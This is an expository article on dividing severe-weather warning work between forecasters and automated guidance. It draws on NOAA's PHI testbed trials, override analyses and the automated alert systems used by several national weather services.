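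The gain is smaller than it sounds, because the models mostly highlighted the same areas as the baseline. When WoFS puts storms in the wrong place, the models usually do too. In earlier tests with a radius of 9 or 18 kilometres instead of 36, they had little or no skill. A forecaster could reasonably accept this guidance as the default for which part of a state to watch, but it isn't precise enough to determine which town to warn. The models' data also covered only warm-season storms, so a forecaster would have a specific reason to depart from the guidance for a January squall line.

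All these results compare guidance with other guidance, not with a warning forecaster working the same storms, so they do not establish the premise that guidance is as good as the forecaster. They also measure how well guidance predicts radar echoes, or severe weather over wide areas, rather than the hazards from a particular storm.

### From average skill to a single storm

Suppose a comparison did show that guidance was better on average. It could still be worse where it matters most, as in this invented record for 1,000 storms, ten of which produced tornadoes:

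| | Tornadoes caught | Tornadoes missed | False alarms | Storms judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 3 | 7 | 5 | 98.8% |
| Forecaster | 8 | 2 | 25 | 97.3% |

The guidance is right more often than the forecaster because it rarely warns and most storms are harmless. But if a missed tornado counts as 10 and a false alarm as 1, the guidance's mistakes add up to 75 and the forecaster's to 45.

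A supporter of deference would answer that the threshold is badly set. The office could set the software to warn at a lower probability and catch more tornadoes, though it would also issue more false alarms. The supporter would add that the forecaster's rate of eight tornadoes caught in ten is only an assumption in the table, and that real forecasters miss many. Both replies are fair, but a lower threshold helps only if the guidance gives dangerous storms somewhat higher probabilities than harmless ones. If it gives a shallow tornadic storm the same 2% as hundreds of ordinary showers, no threshold will separate them.

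Some evidence suggests that machine-learning models handle extremes poorly. The Korea Meteorological Administration has run global models such as GraphCast since 2024, and its staff report that the models tend to underestimate summer downpours (EMS 2026, a set of abstracts from the European Meteorological Society's annual meeting). These models forecast days ahead and work differently from nowcasts, so nowcasts may not share this weakness. Even if they do, a known bias is a good reason to override, and the default view allows for that. Its supporters would want the office to list such exceptions in advance, because experts who choose them case by case tend to find too many.

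Overconfident ensembles cause a different problem. An office that treats a missed flash flood as ten times as bad as a false alarm should warn once the chance of a flood exceeds one in 11, or about 9%. If one of 16 runs shows the town flooding, the ensemble's probability is 6%, and a forecaster who defers to it issues no warning. But if the runs are too alike and the real chance is 15%, the office should have warned. The forecaster also loses a useful cue, because the runs differ so little.

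Supporters would recalibrate the ensemble. When one run in 16 shows a flood, the developers would replace the raw probability with how often floods followed such forecasts in the past. Flora and colleagues adjusted their probabilities with a similar method, and the results were close to how often severe weather occurred, although the U-Net's probabilities were still somewhat too high between 30% and 80%. But recalibration needs many past cases, and there are few for the most violent storms. It also corrects the average over many forecasts, so the probability for an unusual storm may still be badly wrong. On present evidence, deferring to StormScope's probabilities for ordinary heavy rain in the next hour is much easier to defend than deferring to NowcastNet's raw probabilities, which would be a mistake.

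### When better forecasts don't make better decisions

A forecast can also score well and still be a poor guide to decisions. Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, compared a physical global model with a machine-learning one by simulating users who always pick the action with the lowest expected cost. In one task, a grower decides whether to protect plants from frost. Suppose an unprotected frost costs 7 and needless protection costs 3. If the chance of frost is p, doing nothing costs 7p on average and protecting costs 3(1 − p), so the grower should protect once p passes 30%. An error that moves the forecast from 25% to 35% changes the decision, but one that moves it from 70% to 80% does not. Standard accuracy scores do not account for the grower's threshold.

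Fifteen days ahead, the two models had similar standard scores for temperature. Using the machine-learning model cut costs by up to 15% for hardy plants, which die only in severe cold, but raised them by up to 11% for tender plants, which die in milder cold. In a similar task about protecting people from heat, the machine-learning model cut costs by up to 9% at the highest temperature thresholds, so it did not always do worse on extremes. The models differed little in a third task, selling wind power.

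The study's conditions were very different from those of operational warning work. The forecasts covered Europe on a coarse grid, Raeth and Ludwig chose the costs themselves, and no human forecaster took part. Their results show that the better model can depend on the decision, which is a problem for anyone who picks guidance by its average score, but not that a forecaster would have decided better than either model.

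A supporter of deference can therefore accept the finding and ask for guidance that developers have tuned and tested on warning decisions. That would require someone to state how many false alarms are as bad as one missed tornado. The US national goals include a target for each kind of error but no rule for weighing one against the other. Forecasters currently make that trade-off themselves for each storm, and an office that adopted a machine default would have to make it openly and in advance.

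### Weather services that already alert by default

In the United States, full automation of this kind is limited to experiments, such as those with probabilistic hazard information (PHI), a warning format in which each storm has a moving, updating probability of a hazard. Switzerland has gone further, and a deep-learning nowcast has driven the thunderstorm alerts in its national weather service's app since summer 2026, according to Swissinfo's *MétéoSwiss adopts AI for thunderstorm warnings*. Every five minutes, the nowcast calculates the probability of hail, lightning and heavy rain for the next hour.

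The new Swiss system replaced another automatic system, not work that forecasters had been doing. The old system used only radar, whereas the new one also uses lightning and terrain data. Inside IT's *Meteoschweiz verbessert Gewitterwarnungen mit KI* (2026) reports the service's statement that the new system catches severe storms more reliably and raises fewer false alarms. The developers' EMS abstract describes testing it against the old algorithm over six storm seasons. Like the StormScope results, that comparison doesn't show whether forecasters would have done better.

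Swiss forecasters appear to have little say over an individual storm alert. MeteoSwiss, the national service, says on its website that software updates the extent and movement of each storm automatically, while meteorologists monitor the storms around the clock. It mentions no step at which a meteorologist approves or edits an alert. For rain over large areas, by contrast, an algorithm has sent forecasters a proposed warning each morning since late 2025, with a level, area, period and expected amount of rain. They can accept, modify or reject it, and they add advice to the public before issuing it. Forecasters have time to do this for a rain warning, but checking every storm in the country every five minutes would be much harder.

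Forecasters at Germany's weather service still draw thunderstorm warnings by hand after a storm appears. The service's developers want to automate the job because a heavy workload can make the warnings inconsistent. But if a nowcast sets the default, the warning level can jump up and down before a storm arrives because the nowcast updates every five minutes, according to their abstract in the same collection. They are testing software that smooths the level over several updates.

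South Korea has sent automatic radar-based alerts to phones since June 2022, using fixed thresholds and extrapolated radar echoes rather than a learned nowcast. A heavy-rain alert goes out when more than 15 millimetres have fallen in 15 minutes and the current rate exceeds 50 millimetres an hour. Staff there use their judgement to change the rules for everyone. They suspended winter alerts because snow flurries were setting them off, and raised the threshold for "rain starting" alerts from 0.1 to 0.5 millimetres an hour to reduce false alarms. After studying three years of rainfall, they also cut the minimum gap between repeat alerts from six hours to four, because the system had been missing new rain during the longer gap.

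## The view that control should pass between forecaster and machine

South Korean staff apply their judgement between storms, by changing the rules that govern every alert. Supporters of shared control want forecasters to apply it during storms, but only to the parts of the forecast that need it. A forecaster might leave a dozen ordinary showers to the software, write the text for a hailstorm while the software updates the storm's outline, and handle a tornadic supercell without the software. The forecaster would take over more of the work on a storm as it strengthened and return it to the software as the storm weakened.

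Shared control is meant to save forecasters' attention for the storms where it matters most. This works only if forecasters can tell which storms those are, and if taking control and giving it back uses less attention than it frees.

### The testbed trials of 2014 to 2017

The fullest trial ran each spring from 2014 to 2017 at NOAA's Hazardous Weather Testbed in Norman, Oklahoma, as part of Forecasting a Continuum of Environmental Threats (FACETs), a programme to rebuild US warnings around probabilities. Today's warning polygon shows people only whether they are inside it. Adrian Campbell, one of the developers of the proposed replacement, Probabilistic Hazard Information (PHI), complained in WeatherNation's *Hazardous Weather Testbed Allows Forecasters to Experiment With New Approach* (2022) that people can't see from the polygon what the storm is doing or which way it is heading. PHI would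 show each storm's moving outline and, ahead of it, a plume giving the probability of severe weather at each place.

Keeping every outline and plume current by hand would leave a forecaster little time for anything else, so Karstens and colleagues built an early, statistical version of ProbSevere into the experimental warning software starting in 2015. It supplied first-guess outlines and probabilities, updated about every two minutes. In 2017 the team added several machine-learning predictions, including one of how each storm's probability would change over time.

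Six forecasters took part in each of the first two years and nine in each of the last two. Three of the 2017 group had taken part before, so the study included 27 different forecasters. They spent most of the first day learning the tools. On later days they worked one displaced real-time case and one live event, thinking aloud while researchers took notes and the software logged their changes. Emergency managers, the local officials who decide when to sound sirens and where to send crews, joined in 2015. Over three years, 27 of them used the forecasters' output to make simulated decisions.

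### One storm through four levels

After the 2015 tests, Karstens and colleagues identified four ways forecasters liked to work with the guidance. They arranged these as levels of automation, simplifying a scale the engineers Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978.

| Level | Storm outline | Speed, direction, probability trend and text |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual forecast | Forecaster | Forecaster |
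| 2. Forecaster geometry | Forecaster | Software supplies at least one |
| 3. Automated geometry | Software | Forecaster supplies at least one |
| 4. Automated forecast | Software | Software |

In a hypothetical case, a storm is one of a dozen showers at 4:00 p.m. ProbSevere gives it a 10% probability, and the forecaster leaves everything to the software, which is level 4. By 4:20 the probability is 45% and radar shows hail aloft. The forecaster keeps the software's outline but raises the probability and writes a short note about hail, which is level 3. At 4:35 the outline spreads to include a harmless neighboring shower. The forecaster redraws it around the dangerous core and leaves the speed and direction to the software, which is level 2. At 4:50 the storm begins to rotate and turn right, and the forecaster takes over completely.

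The forecaster can give control back in the same stages. At 5:30 the rotation fades, and the forecaster returns the storm's speed and direction to the software but keeps the hand-drawn outline. At 5:45 the software's outline fits the storm again, so the forecaster releases that too and keeps only the text. By 6:00 only rain is left, and the forecaster releases the storm entirely. These three steps and the three for taking control are the six transfers that Karstens and colleagues describe. Forecasters wanted to be able to jump between any two levels of control, because storms do not always change this gradually.

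The software could not issue a warning on its own at any level. In 2015 the researchers had given emergency managers only probabilities, but the managers' standing plans depended on warnings, so they tried to work out whether each probability amounted to one. From 2016 every automated storm started with an advisory, which ranks below a warning, and only a forecaster could upgrade it. Sharing control of the outlines did not make forecasters agree on when to warn. Warnings made up about two-thirds of the products they issued, but the share ranged from 50% to 95% among individual forecasters.

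### What the forecasters did

In 2015 forecasters made about 60% of the automatable forecasts by hand and split the rest between levels 2 and 3. In 2016 they left the outline to the software (level 3) in more than 80% of them. The mix was slightly more even in 2017, though level 3 still dominated. These percentages cover only levels 1 to 3, so they exclude storms that forecasters left entirely to the software.

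Who had control depended mainly on a storm's severity. Forecasters tended to leave weak storms to the software and take full control of the most dangerous ones, and they switched as severity changed. Tornado forecasts stayed almost entirely manual. The 2015 software had proposed tornado outlines wherever radar showed strong rotation, but there were so many that forecasters deleted them and started again. They recommended drawing tornado outlines by hand, which is feasible because an office rarely has many tornado warnings at once. Karstens and colleagues cite a finding that the peak number in effect was four or fewer in about 93% of cases, and five or fewer in about 97%. But PHI would also cover storms too weak for a warning, so a forecaster using it would have more outlines to manage than those figures suggest.

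Forecasters working at levels 2 and 3 in 2016 and 2017 also overrode some parts of a forecast more often than others. They overrode the discussion text and the probability trend more than 80% of the time, the storm's speed and direction 40% to 50% of the time, and its outline 10% to 20% of the time.

That division of work suited the people using the forecasts. When six emergency managers rated the parts of a forecast in 2017, all six gave the forecaster's written discussion ten out of ten. The storm's arrival time came second, ahead of any probability. Keeping the arrival time accurate requires constantly moving the outline to where the storm is, which is tedious for a person and easy for a computer. This is probably the trial's best argument for shared control, though it rests on six people's preferences. It also suggests a simpler arrangement than passing whole storms back and forth, with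 the software always tracking the storms and the forecaster always explaining the forecast.

Later tests showed a similar pattern with different hazards. Berry, Lyza and colleagues (2024), in *The Experimental Warning Program 2022–2023 Experiment Summary*, report that in 2022 forecasters responsible for several hazards at once handled tornadoes first, then hail and wind, then lightning if they had time. Most were comfortable leaving lightning to the automation.

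### What an override rate measures

Karstens and colleagues attribute the year-to-year changes in these figures to changes in the tools for using ProbSevere, rather than to forecasters distrusting it in 2015 and coming to trust it by 2016. Forecasters differed somewhat from one another within each year, but the differences between years were bigger, and the fundamentals of ProbSevere had changed little.

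The log could be misleading because of a software fault in 2016. Forecasters could adjust a storm's outline while the software still had control of it, but the software discarded the adjustment when the forecast went out. Training dealt with part of the problem that year, and in 2017 the developers removed the editing controls from level 3. Karstens and colleagues connect the fault to how rarely forecasters used level 2 in 2016. Some of the 80% of forecasts in which the software kept the outline may therefore have come from forecasters who had tried to change it.

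The comparison with 2015 is also flawed because that was the only year in which the software offered rotation-based tornado outlines, which forecasters seldom used. In 2016 and 2017 forecasters produced all tornado outlines manually, so the figures for those years probably cover mainly hail and wind. Part of the apparent conversion between 2015 and 2016 may reflect a change in which forecasts counted as automatable.

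Forecasters used ProbSevere's current probability as the starting value, or first guess, for their own forecast of a storm in about 5% of cases in 2016 and about 30% in 2017 (Harrison 2018, *Correcting, Improving, and Verifying Automated Guidance in a New Warning Paradigm*). In 2016 the software drew a straight line from that value down to zero at the end of the forecast. A storm at 80% with a 40-minute forecast would be down to 40% after 20 minutes, even if it was still growing. In 2017 Harrison replaced the line with a curve predicted by several machine-learning models, trained on how ProbSevere's probabilities had changed as past storms aged.

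Karstens and colleagues think the new curve is the likely reason for the increase. If so, forecasters became six times as willing to accept a number because the curve that came after it had improved. Other changes may also have contributed. That year the researchers had relabelled the probability tool as "forecast confidence", most of the forecasters were new, and the storms were different.

Override rates also don't measure how much forecasters change the guidance. Moving a probability from 87% to 90% counts as an override, and so does moving it from 87% to 20%. Harrison compared the forecasters' probabilities with the first guess in the 2017 archived cases and found a median difference of only about three percentage points, with most changes upward. Since forecasters overrode the trend more than 80% of the time, many of those overrides must have been small. However, the cases were outbreaks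 of very severe weather, and nearly every storm that forecasters warned on had a ProbSevere value above 90%. Forecasters have little reason to change the guidance much for such storms, so marginal storms might have produced larger changes.

### When the software loses the storm

Much of the early resistance to automation had little to do with probabilities. Forecasters took control because the software kept losing track of storms.

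ProbSevere finds a storm by locating a peak of at least 35 dBZ on the radar map and growing an outline outward until it covers at least 20 square kilometres. It gives the outline an identification number and, when new radar data arrive, looks for the same storm mainly by the position of the outline's centre. In the testbed, the software attached each forecaster's warning to the storm's number.

If a line of storms 60 kilometres long splits in half, the centre of each piece is 15 kilometres from the centre of the original line, so the tracker may treat both as new storms and renumber them. The old number then disappears along with the warning attached to it, although the weather is just as dangerous. Harrison reports that forecasters' warnings did vanish temporarily in this way in 2015 and 2016. He calls a break in tracking "justified" when the storm really has merged, split or changed shape.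 Other breaks were "unjustified", because the number changed while the storm looked much the same.

In 2015 forecasters dealt with these failures by taking over the outline. That stopped the warnings from vanishing, but forecasters then had to move the outline by hand, which automation was supposed to do for them. The decision was still sensible, because a forecaster could think ProbSevere's probability was excellent and reasonably refuse to attach a tornado warning to an outline that might disappear.

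In 2016, Karstens and colleagues tried a way to repair forecasts when tracking failed. The software kept the forecaster's outline on the map and hid any new machine outline that overlapped it. The forecaster could then let the old forecast expire or transfer its settings to the new outline. This worked well on days with a few scattered storms. Forecasters most needed help on days when neighbouring storms kept merging and splitting, but the tactic was least useful then because they had to make one repair after another.

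For 2017, Harrison wrote a program to make most of these repairs automatically. It projected a lost storm forward along its recent path and restored the old number if the centre of a new outline lay within 10 kilometres of the projected point. A merger or split can move the centre farther than that, so the program also checked whether the centre of one outline fell inside or very near the other. The researchers noticed far fewer unjustified breaks but describe the improvement as anecdotal.

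Developers were still working on the problem six years later. In tests in 2022, a plume could lengthen and shrink, or swing from side to side, as the software revised its estimate of the storm's motion. For 2023 the developers smoothed the outlines and added a Kalman filter, a method that follows lasting changes in a noisy measurement and damps brief ones. Berry and colleagues report that forecasters then started from the automated outline in more than 80% of forecasts and made only slight changes to parts of it. The probabilities in these tests came from newer machine-learning models. The tests involved 27 forecasters over the two years according to the summary's text, or 37 according to its overview table.

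One forecaster who took part in both 2022 and 2023 reported spending "much more time doing data analysis and looking at the actual radar data". Supporters of forecaster-led warning want forecasters to spend their time this way, and in this case automation made that possible. But the forecaster already had a year's practice with the tool, and people who disliked the first test may not have returned for the second. Newcomers in 2023 rated their workload about the same as first-time users had in 2022, so practice may have helped the returning forecasters more than the new tracking did.

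### What handing over costs

A forecaster who takes control of a storm also has to keep its outline up to date. If each hand-drawn outline needs an update every five minutes and each update takes a minute, five storms would take up all of the forecaster's time and leave none for radar. This is consistent with Karstens and colleagues' estimate that one forecaster can manage four or five storms by hand. A forecaster who takes over a sixth storm has to neglect one of the others or return it to the machine.

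Poorly designed controls also take up forecasters' time. In 2014 forecasters needed between 30 seconds and two minutes to create or update a forecast. In 2016 these tasks took about a minute longer than in the other years, and Karstens and colleagues suggest this was partly because the division between levels 2 and 3 was confusing. They also blame extra steps, including a trial in which forecasters chose the probability that would define a warning's edge. When the team removed these obstacles in 2017, the times fell again. A minute is a large part of the time available for a tornado warning, since some tornadoes last only a few minutes.

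Dividing storms by severity is harder, because someone first has to judge how severe each storm is. For a storm left at level 4, that judgement comes mostly from the software. If ProbSevere wrongly gives a shallow, rotating storm a 5% probability, the forecaster may rely on that figure and leave the storm with the software, when a person is needed to correct the error. Severity also measures what is at stake, and forecasters do not necessarily judge better than the software when the stakes are high. The software may do very well on a textbook supercell and badly on a marginal storm. To give control to whichever does better, offices would need records of how forecasters and software perform on each type of storm. The PHI trials instead let forecasters choose by judgement.

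Supporters of shared control can answer that the software should alert the forecaster when a storm needs attention. The 2023 version did this in four situations: when the automated probability rose quickly, when it had moved away from the forecaster's figure, when tracking stopped, and when the forecaster had not touched a storm for 20 minutes. Forecasters liked the small icons that appeared beside a storm and stayed until they responded, but they often missed the banners in the corner of the screen, which disappeared after ten seconds. Such alerts help when the software detects a change in a storm. An alert based on rising probability cannot flag a shallow storm whose probability never rises, so the forecaster still has to check the storms with low automated probabilities.

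The trial's design also limits how much it can prove. It had only nine forecasters in a year, and the team changed the software between years and, in 2016, during the tests. The researchers did this deliberately so they could fix problems with the forecasters' help as they found them, and they say the results may not apply to all forecasters. The tests revealed that warnings vanished when storms split, but they were poorly suited to measuring how much each repair changed forecasters' behaviour. Everyone used the same version at the same time, so there was no comparison group.

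The storms were real and some were happening live, but nobody's safety depended on the testbed forecasts either. Forecasters might have handed more to the machine than they would at work, since they had come to try it out and would not have to explain a missed tornado. Or they might have made more changes than usual because researchers were watching them and asking for their thoughts. The trial can't separate these effects. It gives much stronger evidence about what forecasters need from the software than about how they would divide the work with it on a real night shift.

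### PHI and FACETs by 2026

More than a decade after the first tests, PHI has not replaced the warning polygon. According to NOAA's FACETs web page in May 2026, the programme was assessing how to proceed, and two related projects, WoFS and Threats-in-Motion, were still in the prototype phase.

Threats-in-Motion, the more modest part of the plan, would keep the ordinary yes-or-no warning but let it move with the storm. Berry (2021), in *Threats-in-Motion*, presents it as a proposed first stage of FACETs for severe-weather warnings. Under current policy, a forecaster cannot extend a warning's area or duration, so a long-lived storm needs a series of separate warnings. Neighbouring farms on either side of a warning polygon's edge can get very different amounts of notice.

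Developers began work on Threats-in-Motion around 2016, according to *Advancing Hazards Forecasting and Decision Support through NOAA Testbeds and Proving Ground*, and have since split it into two versions. With the "Tiny" version, the forecaster moves the existing warning forward by hand and reissues it. With the "Taller" version, the forecaster switches on a setting called Persist, and the software moves the warning forward every minute until the forecaster returns to it. *Advancing Warnings* (Bates, Berry and colleagues, January 2024) described the products as "inching closer to becoming a reality", with the Tiny version to come first.

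The Taller version would bring shared control, and its risks, into everyday warning work. If a supercell turns right while the forecaster is busy elsewhere, the software will keep moving the warning along the old path. *Emergency Manager Preferences for Rapidly Updating Severe Weather Warnings* (2025) lists uncertain storm motion and the time between forecasters' interventions among the sources of instability that testbed research had found in moving warnings. The 2022 tests also revealed a more basic fault that would make it hard for an office to rely on shared control. Warnings locked at seemingly random moments, and forecasters could not update them until someone released the lock. Berry and colleagues were still investigating the cause after the experiment.

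Some of the supporting software is already used in operations. Calhoun, Campbell and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Hazard Information and Threats-in-Motion*, name Hazard Services, the Weather Service's newer system for issuing warnings, as the possible route into practice for ideas from the PHI tests. The office in Charleston, South Carolina, used it to issue 67 warnings during Hurricane Helene in September 2024, according to Barosh (2025), in *New software, Hazard Services, successfully supports Charleston weather forecast office*. The St. Louis office used the version for severe storms during an outbreak in March 2025, when its forecasters issued 20 tornado warnings and 30 severe storm warnings in four days. US Harbors' *New Hazardous Weather Warning System Proves its Mettle* (2025) credits the software with making that work faster and easier, but this claim doesn't cover the quality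 of the warnings.

PHI has moved toward full automation. After the 2023 tests, its developers began preparing a version that needs no forecaster to manage the plumes, for trials with local offices. *Creation and Use of Automated Storm-Based Probabilistic Hazard Information* (Calhoun, Satrio and colleagues, 2025) reports that forecasters have used PHI to follow storm trends and guide their warning decisions, and that it "shows promise" for making warnings more accurate and consistent. NSSL's *Improving the watch to warning space with PHI and WoFS* describes a related product that combines PHI with WoFS. Its warning mode updates every five minutes and covers the next one or two hours, and its forecast mode reaches up to four hours ahead.

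In this form, PHI is guidance like any other. The 2022 tests included a similar arrangement, in which one forecaster managed the PHI and a colleague could consult it while issuing conventional warnings. With the fully automated version, forecasters don't have to redraw outlines or repair broken tracks, but they also can't correct the probability before their colleagues see it. They use their own judgement only when deciding whether to issue the warning.

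## Do forecasters' changes improve the guidance?

Taking away forecasters' power to correct PHI is a loss only if their corrections improve it. Supporters of forecaster-led warning expect that they do, because forecasters know things the software doesn't. Supporters of a machine default expect most corrections to make it worse. Supporters of shared control expect the effect to depend on the storm and on which part of the forecast is changed. To test these views, researchers have to score forecasts for the same storms with and without the forecaster's changes. Few have done this for warnings, and the guidance they tested dates from 2014 to 2017.

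### Ten overrides with opposite results

The number of overrides is very weak evidence of whether they improve the guidance. In an invented example, an office has 100 storms, 20 of which turn severe. The machine alone would warn on 24 storms, with 14 hits and ten false alarms, and miss six severe storms. Two forecasters each override it on ten storms, cancelling five of its warnings and adding five of their own. They would have the same override count even if one mostly corrected the machine's errors and the other mostly introduced new ones.

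One forecaster overrides the machine only with a specific reason from radar or a spotter. Four of the five warnings this forecaster cancels would have been false alarms, and three of the five added warnings catch severe storms. The other forecaster in effect picks the ten storms at random. Most of the machine's warnings are right, and nearly all the storms it doesn't warn for are harmless, so random picks will typically cancel three hits and two false alarms and add five false alarms.

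| | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Critical success index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 14 | 6 | 10 | 47% |
| Selective overrides | 16 | 4 | 8 | 57% |
| Indiscriminate overrides | 11 | 9 | 13 | 33% |

Both forecasters override the machine on 10% of storms and finish with 24 warnings, so an office that logged only those two figures could not tell the forecasters apart.

It also matters whether an override adds a warning or cancels one. Suppose a missed severe storm is as bad as ten false alarms. The selective forecaster's added warnings prevent three misses but cause two false alarms, a net gain equivalent to avoiding 28 false alarms. The cancellations remove four false alarms but cause one miss, a net loss equivalent to six false alarms. With this weighting, a warning is worthwhile when the chance of a severe storm is above one in 11, so forecasters should cancel warnings only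 if they would be right more than ten times in 11. Even this skilful forecaster should have left the machine's warnings in place, but a study that pooled all ten overrides would show only a net gain.

### Hail probabilities in 2014

*Findings from the 2014 Hazardous Weather Testbed Probabilistic Hazard Information Experiment* (Karstens, Stumpf and colleagues, 2014) describes a controlled experiment from the first year of the PHI trials. Six forecasters from four Weather Service regions came to Norman, two a week for three weeks. They worked one case with the ordinary warning software and another with the PHI tool.

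Both cases were hailstorms. *Evaluation of a Probabilistic Forecasting Methodology for Severe Convective Weather* (Karstens, Stumpf and colleagues, 2015) found that the forecasters' probabilities were more skilful than ordinary warnings and fairly well calibrated at low probabilities. In 2018, Karstens and colleagues summarized the comparison with automation. They said automated PHI could give better-calibrated probabilities and less false-alarm area (warned ground where nothing severe happened), but did worse than the human forecasts on other verification measures.

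Harrison reports that forecasters' middling and high probabilities were much too high, and that on average their calibration was below the line that separates skill from no skill. For example, if hail occurs in 20% of all cases, the line for forecasts of 80% is at 50%. When hail follows exactly half of those forecasts, their squared error is the same as if the forecaster had said 20% every time, and when it follows fewer, the error is larger. For the 2014 forecasters, hail was not much more common after high probabilities than after low ones. The automated probabilities were also too high, but they stayed on the skilful side of the line, even though the software simply lowered each storm's probability in a straight line from its starting value to zero.

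However, the automation had an advantage. The researchers counted hail as having occurred when a radar-based estimate of hail size reached one inch, and the 2014 guidance drew on the same estimate. The guidance might have scored lower against hail observed on the ground. The forecasters were also new to the tool and had little experience of giving probabilities for individual storms.

The lower scores on other measures are also hard to interpret. To score a probability map as a warning, researchers choose a threshold and treat everything above it as warned. A higher threshold shrinks the warned area, which reduces false-alarm area but leaves more hail outside it. Karstens, Stumpf and colleagues attributed the falling scores to applying a method meant for yes-or-no warnings to probabilities. The experiment gives some reason to prefer the machine's numbers for hail, but it doesn't show whether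 a forecaster who starts from those numbers and changes a few would improve or worsen them.

### Changes to storm outlines in 2017

By 2017 the developers thought some changes were making the guidance worse. Harrison, Karstens and McGovern (2017) wrote in *Verification and Analysis of Probabilistic Hazards Information Guidance* that forecasters in the first three years had trouble understanding the basis for the automated output, which in many instances led to "frequent, and sometimes detrimental, adjustments". They called the analysis preliminary and gave no count of the harmful changes. Poor understanding is a plausible cause, but forecasters also had good reason to take over outlines that might vanish when the tracking failed.

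Harrison's thesis contains a more direct test, using three archived outbreaks on the Plains for which the 2017 forecasters had issued 2,428 plumes covering 186 storms. Harrison made three versions of each plume. The first kept everything the forecaster had done. The second removed the buffer, an extra margin that forecasters could add around a storm. The third restored the machine's own outline and motion. Harrison then checked the plumes against storm reports, which record hail, damaging wind or a tornado at a particular place and time.

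At the time of a report, 75% of the forecasters' plumes covered its location, compared with 70% of the machine's. Without the buffers that forecasters added to enlarge the warned area, their figure fell to 69%. The buffers therefore accounted for all of the improvement, and the forecasters' other changes, such as correcting the storm's motion, made no visible difference. About 60% of reports had a warning in all three versions, and this share stayed nearly identical across them up to 15 minutes ahead. The machine's plumes did slightly better between 20 and 35 minutes ahead, and the forecasters' did slightly better beyond 40.

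Harrison concluded that the forecasters had added value, particularly at longer lead times. The figures support this only weakly, because each forecaster's cases contained 41 storm reports and a single report therefore shifts the detection rate by more than two percentage points. Many of the 2,428 plumes also describe nearly the same situation, because they were updated every few minutes.

The measured benefit of the buffer also overstates its value. The Weather Service verifies warning areas with storm report points, as Stumpf (2015) explains, so a bigger area is more likely to contain one. If a storm's outline is a circle with a radius of 10 kilometres, a 5-kilometre buffer more than doubles its area, and Harrison did not measure how much of the extra area was a false alarm. Software could also add the buffer without any judgement. When Harrison put 5 kilometres around every automated plume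 in a much larger set of storms from 2015, the share that covered a report rose from about 80% to 89%. This is an argument for adding the buffer to the default setting for everyone. The best argument for leaving it to forecasters is that a tornado usually forms on one flank of a supercell, so a buffer on that side alone would cover less ground unnecessarily. The 2017 software let forecasters shift a buffer this way, but Harrison's figures don't separate shifted buffers from even ones.

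The machine-only version also relied on forecasters, who had already chosen which storms to warn on and for how long. Harrison kept those choices in all three versions, so the test measured how well forecasters edit shapes and motion, which is a small part of their work.

### Probabilities scored against the machine's own later values

Harrison compared the forecasters' probabilities in the same cases with the first guess from the machine-learning model that predicted each storm's trend. The forecasters' median probability was about 95% when they issued a plume and 88% for 20 minutes later, compared with 90% and 77% for the first guess. Harrison found that the forecasters' changes improved the guidance on balance, although individual changes were typically small.

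But the comparison scored forecasts against the probability that ProbSevere itself later gave the storm, so it shows whether the forecaster or the first guess better predicted ProbSevere's output. Suppose a forecaster expects a storm to weaken and lowers its probability for 40 minutes ahead to 60%. The storm does weaken and produces nothing severe, but ProbSevere still gives it a probability of 95%. Under Harrison's method, the forecaster's number is wrong by 35 points, while a first guess of 90% is wrong by only 5.

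Forecasters tended to lower their probabilities for later times, steeply beyond 45 minutes. Their low probabilities were much too low, while the model's first guess was well calibrated by the same standard. Harrison suggests that the two sets of probabilities partly meant different things. Forecasters were asked on screen for their "forecast confidence", which was naturally lower for later times, whereas the model had learned to predict ProbSevere's future output. Only 47 plumes lasted longer than 45 minutes, too few to settle whether the forecasters or the model were right about them.

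The 2017 outbreaks also gave forecasters little room to improve on the trend model, because nearly every warned storm was above 90%. When Harrison tested a slightly fuller version of the model on ordinary data from 2015, its predictions missed ProbSevere's later value by about 20 percentage points on average, an error that a forecaster with real insight could reduce considerably.

### Automated plumes and official warnings

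In the largest comparison, Harrison matched the automated plumes and 10,831 official warnings from April to June 2015 with storm reports. ProbSevere doesn't decide which storms need a warning, so Harrison assumed a forecaster who warned on every storm that later produced a report, on no others, and as early as possible.

Even with this perfect choice of storms, the plumes covered only about 80% of the reports by the time the reported events happened. The official warnings covered 78%, although forecasters issued them without knowing which storms would turn severe. Coverage was about equal up to ten minutes ahead, but between 20 and 40 minutes ahead the plumes covered 15 to 20 percentage points more of the reports than the warnings did.

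Much of that lead came from the plumes being larger and lasting longer. On average, they lasted 77 minutes, compared with 45 for the warnings, and covered about 6,000 square kilometres, compared with 2,200. Even after adjusting for duration, the typical plume covered 50% more area than the typical warning. An office could get part of the same benefit by drawing larger polygons for longer periods, but this would put more people under warnings for storms that never reached them.

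Karstens and colleagues took the similar hit rates as a sign that forecasters could attach their warnings to ProbSevere's plumes without losing performance. That is a fair reading, and it supports letting the software draw the outlines. The result is much weaker evidence for letting the software decide when to warn. After Harrison had repaired the tracking, the data contained about 1.5 million storm objects, and fewer than 1% were linked to a storm report. Picking out those few is most of the forecaster's job, and the analysis picked them out with hindsight. It also left out false alarms on storms that produced nothing, which are a large part of the downside of warning for real forecasters.

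In the thesis, Harrison also widened every official warning by 10 kilometres, which raised the share of reports covered by only one percentage point. The extra margin would have caught many more if badly drawn polygons had been the main problem, so Harrison inferred that most of the misses came from the limits of what meteorologists know about storms. Forecasters and software can therefore both draw an adequate outline, and better guidance would help most with deciding which storms are dangerous. The testbeds' before-and-after comparisons have hardly measured how well forecasters make that decision.

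### Tornado forecasts drawn by hand

Supporters of forecaster-led warning would expect human judgement to help most with tornadoes. In a student research project, *Tornado Warning Decision Making with the Probabilistic Hazard Information Tool* (2021), Gillespie, LaDue and Karstens analysed what forecasters said aloud during two of the 2017 cases. Nine forecasters took part that year, but only one each week handled tornadoes, so the findings come from three people. They drew every tornado forecast by hand, as a curve of their confidence over the next hour, and there was no automated version to compare with theirs.

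The forecasters were better at anticipating that a tornado would form than at judging how long it would last. In the Kansas case, one of them noticed rotation aloft, saw support for it in the Warn-on-Forecast System, and issued an advisory 19 minutes before a brief tornado. Another issued a warning for the same tornado five minutes after it touched down. The same storm later produced a violent tornado that lasted 90 minutes. All three forecasters kept their confidence high for at least the next 15 minutes, but none expected the tornado to last 90. The day's outlook had called for only a slight risk of severe weather.

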